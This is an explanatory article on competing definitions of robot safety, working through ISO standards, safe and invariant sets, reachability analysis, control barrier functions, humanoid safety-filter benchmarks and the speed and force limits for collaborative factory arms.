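# What counts as a safe robot: competing definitions and the irregular shape of safe states

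## Why "a safe robot" has no single definition

Robot safety is the part of engineering that deals with the harm robots can do and how to prevent it. It covers machines as different as a welding arm behind a fence, a driverless car and a humanoid that walks among people. Designers, standards committees and regulators define "safe" by different tests, and a robot can pass one and fail another.

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) wrote in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* that the intuitive notion of "a safe legged robot" is ambiguous, and that researchers use widely different methods to suggest, prove or describe it, without any agreement. Weng and colleagues added that even after someone has settled what "safe" means, the conditions under which a given robot is safe can form an irregular set, dented and asymmetric from left to right.

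### The definition in machinery standards

The closest thing to a shared definition comes from *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published to advise committees that draft standards for particular products. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society".

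A safe product can still hurt someone. ISO/IEC say that reading "safe" as "protected from all hazards" is a misunderstanding, and they advise drafters to replace the word where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

Robots also fall under ISO 12100, the general standard for designing machines. Researchers often quote an ISO definition of safety, though not always the same one. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 12100 for "freedom from unacceptable risk". *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) gives ISO's definition as a robot's ability to operate within limits that reduce the risk to humans to an acceptable level. But ISO 12100 (*Safety of machinery*,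 2010) does not define safety in its list of terms. Its closest statement, in the introduction, describes a machine that can do its job throughout its life at an adequately reduced risk. Risk reduction is "adequate" if it at least meets legal requirements, taking the state of the art into account.

All these wordings define safety as reducing risk far enough, but none says how far that is. Guide 51 lists considerations, including cost and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, but they don't provide a way to calculate how many collisions a year a delivery robot may have. Guide 51 and ISO 12100 also define harm differently. Guide 51 includes damage to property and the environment, while ISO 12100 covers only injury and damage to health and leaves out property and domestic animals. A delivery robot that breaks a shop window and hurts nobody has therefore caused harm under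 Guide 51 but not under ISO 12100. A robot can also stop being acceptable over time, even if it hasn't changed. ISO notes that an acceptable design may no longer be justifiable once technology allows an equivalent machine with lower risk.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, adopts the idea of tolerable risk from Guide 51 and makes compliance with the law the minimum. It adds that risk is usually tolerable once further feasible measures would no longer reduce it much. A new draft appeared in July 2026 and was open for comment until 14 September, according to *Safety of machinery* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body.

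### Several definitions in use at once

Researchers have not agreed on a definition either. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned software, distinguishes three traditions. Functional safety developed around industrial robots and deals with broken components and software faults. Physical safety came with robots that share a workspace with people, and it limits the force and pressure of a collision. Behavioural safety concerns bad decisions by a robot that is in perfect working order but only partly perceives its surroundings. The survey treats the traditions as cumulative, which seems right, because a robot that makes good decisions can still hurt someone if its brake jams.

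They then propose their own definition, under which a safe system stays controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with human intent despite faults, attacks and surprises. This definition requires much more than Guide 51's. A robot that never injured anyone would still fail to meet it if nobody could interpret the robot's decisions. Other researchers extend "safe" to cover whether people find a robot predictable and trustworthy, as in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026).

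The choice of definition affects what gets tested. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes how the participants in a robot trial agreed on what to test. For a robot in a public library, they chose ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, and ISO/TS 15066, which covers industrial robots that work beside people, as their core standards. For a robot that cleans a pedestrian underpass, they chose IEC 63327, a standard for floor-cleaning machines. In both cases they discussed testing electrical safety but dropped it as not feasible at such an event, so a good safety result there would not show whether the robot could give someone a shock.

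### The basic terms, with a robot waiter

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, uses a restaurant robot as its running example. The robot has a wheeled base, an arm and laser sensors, and it takes orders, carries food and clears tables. Its requirements include not crashing into people and not exceeding 0.8 metres per second.

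The *state* of this robot is the list of quantities that describe it and its surroundings at one moment, such as its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest guest. Its *controller* is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A *disturbance* is anything other than the controller's commands that affects the robot's motion, such as a wet patch on the floor or a shove from a guest.

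The *failure set* contains the states that a given definition counts as unsafe. If only contact with a person counts, the set excludes a robot crossing an empty room at 1 metre per second. Adding a speed limit below 1 metre per second to the definition would put that robot in the failure set.

A tester also has to decide which states to examine, perhaps every speed up to 0.8 metres per second anywhere in the dining room. These states make up the *operational state space*. The *safe set* is the part of that space from which the robot stays out of the failure set, given its controller and the disturbances the tester allows for. It is usually smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. At full speed, five centimetres from a guest's leg, the robot has touched nobody, but it can no longer stop in time.

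Weng and colleagues give these ideas a mathematical form. They write the motion as s(t+1) = f(s(t); ω(t)), where s is the state, ω stands for the disturbances, and f includes the robot, its controller and whatever the tester does to the robot. A set of states Φ is safe if every run of K time steps that starts in Φ stays in Φ and never enters the failure set. Since each run ends in Φ, another can start from there, so the guarantee holds indefinitely. Mathematicians call such a set *forward invariant*. The definition is exact, but it depends on the choice of operational state space and failure set, which the mathematics does not determine. Weng and colleagues say that neither is unique.

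### Five questions to ask of any safety claim

Two people who disagree about whether the waiter robot is safe may be disagreeing about any of five things:

1. What does the word "safe" describe?
2. What counts as failure?
3. Which disturbances must the robot withstand?
4. For how long, and with what probability, must it avoid failure?
5. What evidence supports the claim?

In ISO 12100, "safe" describes a machine over its whole life. Weng and colleagues use the word for a set of states. Obi and colleagues, who work on robots that take spoken or written commands, call a command operationally safe if carrying it out never brings the robot into a foreseeable hazardous situation. Telling a robot to bring hot coffee might then be safe if the coffee is for an adult but unsafe if it is for a small child. Zanella and colleagues apply the word most broadly, to the whole encounter, so safety depends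 on the surroundings, the task and what the people do. On that view, the waiter robot can be certified only as used in a particular restaurant.

Definitions of safety also differ on what counts as failure. Weng and colleagues study walking, so they count only falls. Zanella and colleagues ask whether a robot that touches people must avoid only injuring them or also causing them pain. Avoiding pain permits far less force. Engineers then have to turn the chosen definition into something a sensor or a test can check. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, compares a robot that crushes a cup with one that reaches for where the cup used to be. The damage may be similar, but the first case calls for a limit on grip force and the second for a check that the robot's information is up to date.

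Disturbances raise a harder problem because they include people. Zanella and colleagues imagine someone running into a robot that is standing still and behaving correctly. If any contact counts as a failure and anyone may run into the robot at any time, no state with a person nearby is safe, whatever the controller does. Standards avoid this problem by requiring designers to consider only foreseeable conduct, including misuse that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour". The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 excludes illegal misuse from the assessment but requires designers to consider cyber threats, so they must account for hacking but not physical vandalism.

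Testers can also draw the line between disturbance and state differently. Weng and colleagues treated floor friction as a disturbance in their tests, but they point out that a tester who can control and measure it could make it part of the state. The waiter robot would then get separate verdicts for wet and dry floors, rather than one verdict for a mixture of the two.

The strictest definition, in terms of time and probability, requires that the robot never leave the safe set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) also lists looser requirements that researchers call safety. One limits the probability of leaving. Another, called a soft constraint, permits temporary violations at a penalty. A third assigns a number to each violation and keeps the average total below a limit. If that limit were an average of one bump per evening, the waiter robot could hit ten guests on Monday and none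 on the next nine evenings and still comply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training by trial and error, says of its own field that "different safe-RL papers solve different problems". Some require safety while the robot is still learning, others only afterwards.

Weng and colleagues describe three main ways to get evidence that a robot is safe. A tester can count failures over a long period, a mathematician can prove safety from a model of the robot, and a laboratory can run the robot through chosen scenarios and score the results. A count yields a single rate, which does not show which situations are dangerous, a proof is only as good as its model, and scenario tests do not establish how many runs are enough. Testers often call the failure rate "risk", but in the standards risk also includes severity.

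The standards include probability in their definition of risk, but ISO concedes in the 2025 draft that only a qualitative estimate is possible in many applications. It also warns that a short accident record, or none, is no reason to presume a low risk. Much of the available evidence comes from simulators. Chur and colleagues found 43 papers mainly on testing in simulation and 13 on testing in the real world.

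### Convex, connected and symmetric sets

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as safe, engineers would still have to find the set of safe states. The shape of that set determines how far they can generalise from the states they test.

Suppose the waiter robot carries a full bowl of soup over the centre of its base. Its motion can be plotted on a chart with forward speed on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 0.8 metres per second, and turn rate on the vertical axis, with left turns above the middle line and right turns below it. In a curve, the soup's sideways acceleration equals speed times turn rate. If the soup spills above 0.3 metres per second squared and the controller holds speed and turn rate steady, the safe set is every point where that product is at most 0.3 in either direction.

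A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and the set of safe speeds and turn rates here is not convex. Driving straight ahead at 0.8 metres per second is safe because the robot is not turning. Spinning on the spot at 2 radians per second (about a third of a full turn each second) is also safe because the bowl stays where it is. But at the midpoint, a speed of 0.4 metres per second and a turn rate of 1 radian per second, the product is 0.4, which is high enough to spill the soup. A tester who finds both extremes safe therefore can't assume that everything between them is safe.

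The set is *connected*, however: the robot can get from any safe point to any other without leaving the set. For example, it can slow to a stop before it starts to spin. If the floor tiles shake the bowl badly whenever the robot drives at between 0.5 and 0.6 metres per second, and every speed in that band counts as a failure, the safe set splits into two pieces, one slow and one fast. The robot is safe in either piece, but it cannot speed up from one to the other without spilling.

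A set is *symmetric* if it stays the same when a direction is reversed. With the bowl in the centre of the tray, left and right turns are equally risky, so the lower half of the chart mirrors the upper. If there is a second dish near the left edge, right turns throw it off sooner than left turns, and the lower half of the safe set shrinks. A robot's safe set can be asymmetric even without an uneven load. One of the walking robots that Weng and colleagues simulated stayed up through 100 trials with a forward-or-backward push of 40 newtons and a sideways push of 25 newtons from its left. When the sideways push came from its right, it fell in five trials out of ten.

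## A cart braking before a wall: safety proved from a model

The simplest case is a cart on a straight track that ends at a wall. The only failure is hitting the wall. The state consists of the cart's distance from the wall and its velocity. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same example to show why a robot that has not yet hit anything may already be unable to avoid a collision.

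### How far away the cart has to be

Suppose the brakes can slow the cart by at most u metres per second every second. A cart moving at v metres per second then needs v/u seconds to stop. Its speed falls steadily from v to 0, so it averages v/2, and the cart covers v/2 × v/u = v²/(2u) metres before it stops. A cart moving towards the wall is therefore safe only if it is at least v²/(2u) metres away. A cart that stands still or moves away from the wall is safe at any distance.

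If the cart is moving at v = 3 m/s and brakes at u = 2 m/s², it stops after 1.5 seconds and travels 2.25 metres. At twice the speed, it needs four times the distance, 9 metres.

These states form the cart's largest safe set, because full braking keeps the cart inside it and no command can prevent a crash from any state outside it. Engineers call a set *controlled invariant* if some permitted command can always keep the machine in it.

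The cart's actual controller may not use that command. Suppose the software brakes at only 1 m/s², perhaps to protect the cargo. The cart then needs 4.5 metres to stop from 3 m/s. If it is 3 metres from the wall at that speed, harder braking could still stop it in time, but under this controller it will hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s. This controller keeps the cart safe only from states at least v²/2 metres from the wall. Those states form a forward invariant set, the kind that Weng and colleagues call safe.

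If one engineer says the cart was safe at 3 metres and another says it wasn't, both may be right, because one is talking about the brakes and the other about the software. The difference matters for repairs, because new software can help a cart that crashes from 3 metres but not one that crashes from 2 metres.

### One wall, then a post

The cart's safe set is convex. For example, the cart is safe when it is 2.25 metres from the wall and approaching at 3 m/s, and also when it is standing still at the wall. Halfway between these two states, it is 1.125 metres away and approaching at 1.5 m/s, and it needs only 0.56 metres to stop. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, while the available distance only halves, so in every state between the two the cart has more room than it needs to stop.

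The set is not symmetric in velocity, though. One metre from the wall, a cart travelling at 3 m/s is safe if it is moving away from the wall but cannot avoid hitting it if it is approaching.

If a thin post at position 0 replaces the wall, the cart can approach it from either side. The cart is safe at rest at +2 metres or −2 metres, but at the midpoint, position 0, it collides with the post, so the safe set is no longer convex. On a track, the cart can't drive round the post, so the set splits into two pieces, each with the same shape as the set for the wall. On an open floor, a cart that could steer would have a connected safe set with a hole in it, which still isn't convex.

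The two pieces mirror each other only if the cart brakes equally well in both directions. If it brakes at 2 m/s² driving forwards and 1 m/s² in reverse, it needs 2.25 metres to stop on one side of the post and 4.5 metres on the other. A tester who measured only the forward side and assumed the other was the same would approve a reversing cart that cannot stop in time.

### Working backwards from failure

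School algebra is enough to find a formula for the cart's safe states. For most robots nobody can write down such a formula, so engineers compute the set of safe states with *reachability analysis*, which starts from failure and works backwards in time.

At 3 m/s, the cart travels 1.25 metres in half a second even under full braking, so if it starts any closer to the wall, it will crash within that time. The zone where a crash is unavoidable extends to 2 metres if we look one second ahead and to 2.25 metres if we look 1.5 seconds ahead. The cart has stopped by then, so looking further ahead adds nothing, and the safe set at this speed begins 2.25 metres from the wall.

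Software does this for all speeds at once. In the standard method, as Derajić describes it, the program lays a grid over the states and stores a number at each grid point, initially the distance to the obstacle. It then steps backwards in time, updating each number using the best permitted command against the worst permitted disturbance. If the new number is larger than the present distance to the obstacle, the program lowers it to that distance, because the cart's closest approach can't be further from the obstacle than the cart is now. It repeats these steps until the numbers settle.

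The finished table, called the *value function*, gives the closest the cart will come to the wall if it does everything right. At 3 metres and 3 m/s, the value is 3 − 2.25 = 0.75 metres. At 2 metres and the same speed, it is −0.25, and any negative value means that a crash is unavoidable. Apart from small grid errors, the method therefore proves that, in the model, the robot can stay safe from every state inside the set and from no state outside it.

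The drawback is that the amount of computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart, which has two state variables, needs 10,000 points, while a robot with six needs a trillion. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables, with computing times from seconds to minutes. That is too slow for a robot that keeps discovering new obstacles, since each arrangement of obstacles needs its own computation.

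To get around this, Derajić trains neural networks in advance on solved examples, and one version handles systems with up to 13 state variables. Near the edge of the safe set, a small network error can turn a negative value into a positive one, so that a state from which a collision is unavoidable is marked as safe. Derajić limits these errors by having the network learn only how much to subtract from the distance to the obstacle. For the cart, that amount is the braking distance. The network can never subtract less than zero, so it can't mark a state inside a known obstacle as safe, but it can still underestimate the braking distance.

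### Rules that keep the cart inside

To keep the cart in the safe set, engineers need a rule for choosing commands, and a *control barrier function* provides one. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The rule requires the rate of change of h to be at least −γh, where γ is a positive constant the engineer picks. This lets h fall quickly when the state is far from the edge but prevents it from falling at the edge.

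For the approaching cart, a suitable h is the distance left over after braking, h = d − v²/(2u), where d is the distance to the wall. If the cart brakes at a rate a, then h changes at the rate −v(1 − a/u), and the rule becomes a ≥ u(1 − γh/v). With γ = 1 per second, and u = 2 m/s² and v = 3 m/s as before, the cart may coast at 5.25 metres from the wall, must brake at 1 m/s² or more at 3.75 metres, and must brake at the full 2 m/s² at 2.25 metres.

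A *safety filter* applies such a rule to commands from another source, such as a planning program or a person with a joystick. At every instant it replaces the requested command with the closest one that satisfies the rule. If an operator lets the cart coast at 3.75 metres, the filter brakes at 1 m/s². If the operator is braking harder, it changes nothing. For many robot models the rule is linear in the command, so a computer can solve this small optimisation problem many times a second. A cruder filter leaves every command unchanged until the last moment and then switches to full braking.

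The theorem behind barrier functions is that a robot never leaves the set if it always obeys the rule and every state in the set has a permitted command that satisfies the rule. A filter can therefore make a controlled invariant set forward invariant. With the filter on, even the gentle controller is safe when the cart starts 2.25 metres from the wall at 3 m/s.

The theorem doesn't include a method for finding h, and the obvious choice, the distance to the wall, can fail. Its rate of change depends on the cart's speed but not on its braking, so the rule wouldn't constrain the braking. Sometimes no permitted command satisfies the rule. Designers then usually let the filter break the rule by a small amount, at a penalty, but Derajić notes that the guarantee holds only while that amount is zero.

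*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. It proves that the value function from reachability analysis can serve as the barrier function, so the filter protects the largest possible safe set rather than just a cautious part of it. The team then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to approximate that function for a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, far too many for a grid-based calculation. A second learned program chose disturbances to make the robot fail. In 50 trials, the robot stayed safe every time with the new filter, 38 percent of the time with a last-moment filter and 16 percent with none.

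The proof covers the exact value function, but the robot ran on a learned approximation, so the evidence for this robot's safety is the 50 trials. Fifty successes are impressive next to 16 percent, but if the trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be almost 6 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### Safe but stuck

A barrier function can keep a robot out of an obstacle of any shape, but the robot may never reach its goal, because the filter picks each command from the present state alone and plans no route. *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (Notomista and Saveriano, 2021) gives an example in which a controller pulls a point towards the origin of a plane. A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred 3 units above the origin. Points coming from above end up on top of the obstacle, 4 units above the origin, where the pull is straight down into it.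 The filter cancels that pull, and no sideways force remains. Nudging the point to one side doesn't free it, because in this example the sideways pull is six times as strong as the downward pull for the same distance and brings the point back to the middle.

That obstacle is convex. Dented obstacles are more likely to trap a robot because the dent funnels it into a pocket. If there are several dented obstacles, each can form a separate trap.

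Notomista and Saveriano address this problem by making the obstacles avoid the robot in a mathematical picture of the scene. A smooth, reversible map turns every obstacle into a ball. As the example shows, rounding the obstacles is not enough, so the program also moves and shrinks the balls. Barrier functions keep the balls from touching the point that represents the robot, touching each other or leaving the picture. The program then updates the map and computes the command that moves the real robot to match.

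Notomista and Saveriano prove that the robot stays safe and gets stuck only when it starts in a set of configurations with zero measure. In one example, that set is a single half-line above the obstacle. A simulated three-link arm and a real wheeled robot both reached their goals with this method but got stuck with the standard filter. The method requires finding the map. Notomista and Saveriano give a formula for star-shaped obstacles, but other shapes may need numerical approximation.

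If failure means collision, a stranded robot is safe, and the proof of its safety is correct. A definition that also requires the robot to reach a target, such as a stable stop, needs a different kind of set, called a reach-avoid set.

### Is a proof only as good as its model?

The proof so far is correct, but it applies only to a cart that brakes at 2 m/s², as the equations assume. If worn brake pads deliver only 1.6 m/s², a cart 2.25 metres from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, exactly on the edge of the proven safe set, hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

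Weng and colleagues turn this objection into a dilemma. With an accurate enough model, engineers can design a robot that is provably safe, so testing is needless. If the model isn't accurate enough, they can't verify the robot with another model, because the same doubt applies to that one. Weng and colleagues accept that designers can often live with model errors, but they are concerned about certification and fair comparison, where an outsider has to rely on the model. Their own method uses no model and instead samples runs of the robot until they can call a set of states "almost safe".

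Engineers can state how wrong a model may be and prove safety for every machine within that range, so the dilemma is wrong to assume that a model is either accurate enough or useless. If the brakes deliver anything from 1.6 to 2 m/s², the proof uses 1.6, and the cart needs 2.81 metres to stop. If the brakes may also take a tenth of a second to respond, the cart travels another 0.3 metres, for a total of about 3.1 metres. The guarantee holds for any real cart whose brakes stay within those limits, even though the model is still inaccurate.

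Oh and colleagues treat such limits as part of the operational design domain, the conditions under which the maker claims the robot works safely. A proof for a dry track doesn't cover ice. Wider limits shrink the safe set. If the engineer allows for the brakes failing completely, every cart moving towards the wall is unsafe.

Finding the right limits still takes measurements. In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) ask when results proved for a model also hold for the real robot. Their condition, *reachset conformance*, is that every measurement from the robot's test runs lies within the range the model predicts for that moment. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) extended the approach to robots that touch things, whose motion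 changes abruptly on contact.

In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) keep the engineer's existing model and compute the smallest error ranges around it that account for all the recorded runs. They also bound the probability that these ranges will fail to account for a new run, without assuming any particular distribution of errors. They tested the method on two simulated systems and on data from an industrial robot.

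How closely the model must match the real system depends on what the engineer wants to prove. Lützow and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that a random disturbance pushes to the left or to the right, where it stays for the next two measurements. A check that treats each moment separately would accept a model in which the pendulum jumps from one side to the other. That model is good enough to prove that the pendulum never swings too far, but proving anything about the order of events requires a model that reproduces whole runs.

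This work resolves half of the dilemma by showing that an inaccurate model can support a proof if the size of its error is known. Measuring that error requires tests on the real machine, and a probability bound drawn from those tests applies only to new runs under the same mix of conditions. Testing therefore remains necessary, but it can take much less work. Once brake tests have established that the cart can always decelerate by at least 1.6 m/s², the proof covers every combination of speed and distance, whereas crash tests could cover only a sample of them.

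The cart's estimate of its own state can be wrong, as well as its model of the brakes. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025), barrier functions require exact knowledge of the robot's state, which real robots often lack. If a sensor reads 2.5 metres when the cart is 2.2 metres from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, the filter calculates that the cart can stop with 0.25 metres to spare, when it actually needs 0.05 metres more than it has. The paper adds a correction that makes the rule robust to such errors, and designers can construct the correction without knowing how large the errors are. The paper demonstrates this only in simulation.

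### Six filters on a simulated humanoid

All of these problems can occur together on a humanoid. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) present *SPARK*, a toolkit and benchmark for safety filters on the Unitree G1, a humanoid they model with 20 independent movements. Each limb has to avoid obstacles and the rest of the body, so the safe set is, in their words, "highly nonconvex".

SPARK includes five filters:

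- The control barrier function filter (CBF) applies the rule described above at all times.
- The safe set algorithm (SSA) waits until a danger score crosses a threshold and then forces the score down at a fixed minimum rate.
- The sublevel safe set algorithm (SSS) also waits for the threshold but then applies the barrier rule.
- The sliding mode algorithm (SMA) corrects only for the most dangerous constraint at that moment.
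- The potential field method (PFM) pushes the part of the robot nearest to an obstacle away from it.

No method was best in every test. When the robot moved its whole body among 50 moving obstacles, CBF and SSS reached the goal without a collision in 85 percent of runs, and SMA came last with 47 percent. When Sun and colleagues fixed the pelvis and moved only the upper body, SMA led with 95 percent and CBF dropped to 48 percent.

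In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) took one SPARK task with stationary obstacles and made it harder. They first compared six filters in the MuJoCo simulator: CBF, SSA, SMA, PFM and two variants labelled RSSA and RSSS. Each filter ran with three random seeds for 5,000 simulation steps. PFM brought the arms closest to their goal but spent the most steps in collision, and SMA spent the fewest.

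They then ran the task with 5, 15 and 30 obstacles and reported results for SSS and four of the original six. The table shows the number of simulation steps in which some part of the robot overlapped an obstacle, so one long contact counts many times.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| SMA | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| PFM | 0 | 258 | 646 |
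| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Four filters tie for first place with 5 obstacles, CBF is best with 15, and SMA is best with 30. Three of the five filters spent fewer steps in collision with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests that the layout of the obstacles mattered as well as their number. The runs often took several hours per seed, so Ghosh and colleagues could do only a few. Small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance, though PFM's rise from 0 to 646 is harder to explain that way.

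In further runs of 2,000 steps, they corrupted only the information that reached the filter. They added random errors to the measured distances, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, or delayed the obstacle data by up to 10 simulation steps. With noisy distances, PFM got sharply worse, while CBF and SSS stayed fairly stable. With delayed data, PFM had the fewest collision steps, and at the longest delay SSA had the most. A filter that performs well with noisy sensors could therefore be a poor choice for a robot whose obstacle data arrives late.

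These results don't contradict the theorems, because the tests didn't meet the theorems' conditions. The theorems require exact information about the state, and noise and delay make that information inexact. Some runs also repeatedly produced the message "No Solution", which suggests that the filter could not find a command that satisfied all its constraints. Ghosh and colleagues did not count how often this happened.

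SPARK's filters also assume that the robot can reach any commanded velocity instantly, a limitation that Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Under this assumption, the cart's braking distance would be zero, and every position in front of the wall would be safe at any speed.

Sun and colleagues also concede that their benchmark can't distinguish collisions that no controller could have avoided from those the filter should have prevented. A cart moving at 3 m/s can avoid the wall only if it starts braking at least 2.25 metres away. Computing the equivalent boundary on a grid is infeasible for a humanoid with 20 independent movements, so a count of its collisions doesn't show how many a better filter would have avoided.

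## A factory arm working beside people: safety as limits on contact and distance

The cart failed if it touched the wall at all. An arm that hands parts to a factory worker all day will probably touch that worker eventually, so the standards for such arms allow some contact and limit how hard it may be. An installer can comply in two main ways, by making the arm stop before anyone can reach it or by keeping it slow enough that a collision shouldn't hurt.

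### Why no arm is "collaborative" on its own

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2011 edition did not deal with arms that share space with people, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). ISO addressed these arms in 2016 with a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which set limits on force, pressure and speed. In 2025, ISO moved most of those requirements into ISO 10218-2, the part of the standard that covers finished installations.

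At the same time, ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot". BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of the same text, states that "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application". The application includes the tool, the workpieces, the program and the surrounding machinery. The danger depends partly on what the arm carries. In ISO's example, one arm may carry a hot metal bolt and another a box of paper tissues. *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) reports that the American edition also replaced "cobot" with "collaborative application".

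Whether an arm is safe to work beside therefore depends on the tool and layout chosen after it leaves the manufacturer, and the company that installs it has to show that the combination is safe. ISO (2025) also applies only to workplaces with working adults and excludes anywhere the public has access, so it doesn't cover the restaurant's waiter robot.

### Stopping before contact

In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors track how far away people are, and the arm slows or stops as they approach. The arm must keep a minimum distance from them that leaves it room to stop in time. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

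S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers before the arm has stopped.
- S_r is the distance the arm covers before it begins to brake.
- S_s is the distance the arm covers while braking.
- C allows for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the arm's own position.

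*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through an example. A person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², so it stops 0.7 seconds after the sensor detects the person. By then the person has walked 1.12 metres. The arm has moved 0.2 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking, the second figure coming from the same formula as for the cart, v²/(2u). The last three terms add 0.33 metres, so the required distance is 1.90 metres, more than half of it due to the person's walking.

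The arm needs about 2.86 metres if the brakes weaken to 1.2 m/s², the reaction takes 0.06 seconds longer and the position uncertainty grows by 0.1 metres. The weaker brakes alone account for 0.70 metres of the increase, partly because the person keeps walking while the arm slows down.

The figure of 1.6 m/s is an assumption about how fast people move. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), it comes from another standard, ISO 13855, which uses 2 m/s for a reaching hand. Someone running at 3 m/s in the original example would need 2.88 metres of clearance and could hit an arm that was still moving. ISO 13855 also gives a value for C. If a light curtain detects objects 30 millimetres across, the installer adds 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres, because a hand can pass some way through the curtain before it is detected.

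*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells where a laser scanner watches two zones around the arm. The arm runs at full speed when the outer zone is clear, slows in proportion to how close a person in that zone is, and stops when someone enters the inner zone. Fixed zones have to allow for the arm's whole reach, which causes needless stops. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that recalculates the distance every 0.1 seconds and surrounds each link of the arm with a sphere that grows as the arm speeds up. With this system, production took 11 percent longer than it would have without safety interventions.

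Distance monitoring produces a safe set that isn't convex. In the original example, the arm is safe moving at 1 m/s with the person 1.90 metres away. It is also safe standing still with the person's hand resting on it, because this method is only meant to prevent contact with a moving arm. Halfway between those states, the arm moves at 0.5 m/s with the person 0.95 metres away. The required separation at that speed is 1.21 metres, so the midpoint is unsafe.

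### Touching gently enough

*Power and force limiting* allows the arm to touch people while it is moving. The installer has to find the speed at which a collision would just reach the permitted force. ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the person's flesh, with stiffness k. The masses, m_R for the robot and m_H for the person, are *effective masses*, meaning only as much of each body as takes part in the collision. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit as follows:

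1. The robot approaches at speed v, and the person stands still. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v/(m_R + m_H).
2. At that moment the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had at the start. The difference is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H).
3. The spring has stored this energy. A spring that pushes back with force F holds F²/(2k).
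4. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit F_max, gives v_max = F_max/√(μk).

Earlier derivations assumed that the robot does not bounce off. Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 sets a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms (reproduced in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*). The force limit doubles to 280 newtons for contact that lasts less than half a second. The specification defines the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. By this rule, the UR10e, an arm made by Universal Robots, has an effective mass of 10.87 kilograms (calculated by Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues,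 2022, *ISO/TS 15066*).

The combined mass μ is then 40 × 10.87/50.87 = 8.55 kilograms, and the permitted speed is 280/√(8.55 × 25,000) = 0.61 m/s. At that speed the arm would press the chest in by 11 millimetres. With the 140-newton limit for sustained contact, the permitted speed is 0.30 m/s.

The next table applies the same calculation to other parts of the body, using the doubled limits. In the last column, the body part is trapped against something and can't move away, which is equivalent to giving it infinite mass.

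| Body region | Force limit, brief contact (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed if free to move (m/s) | Speed if trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Abdomen | 220 | 10 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Lower arm | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Hand | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| Lower leg | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

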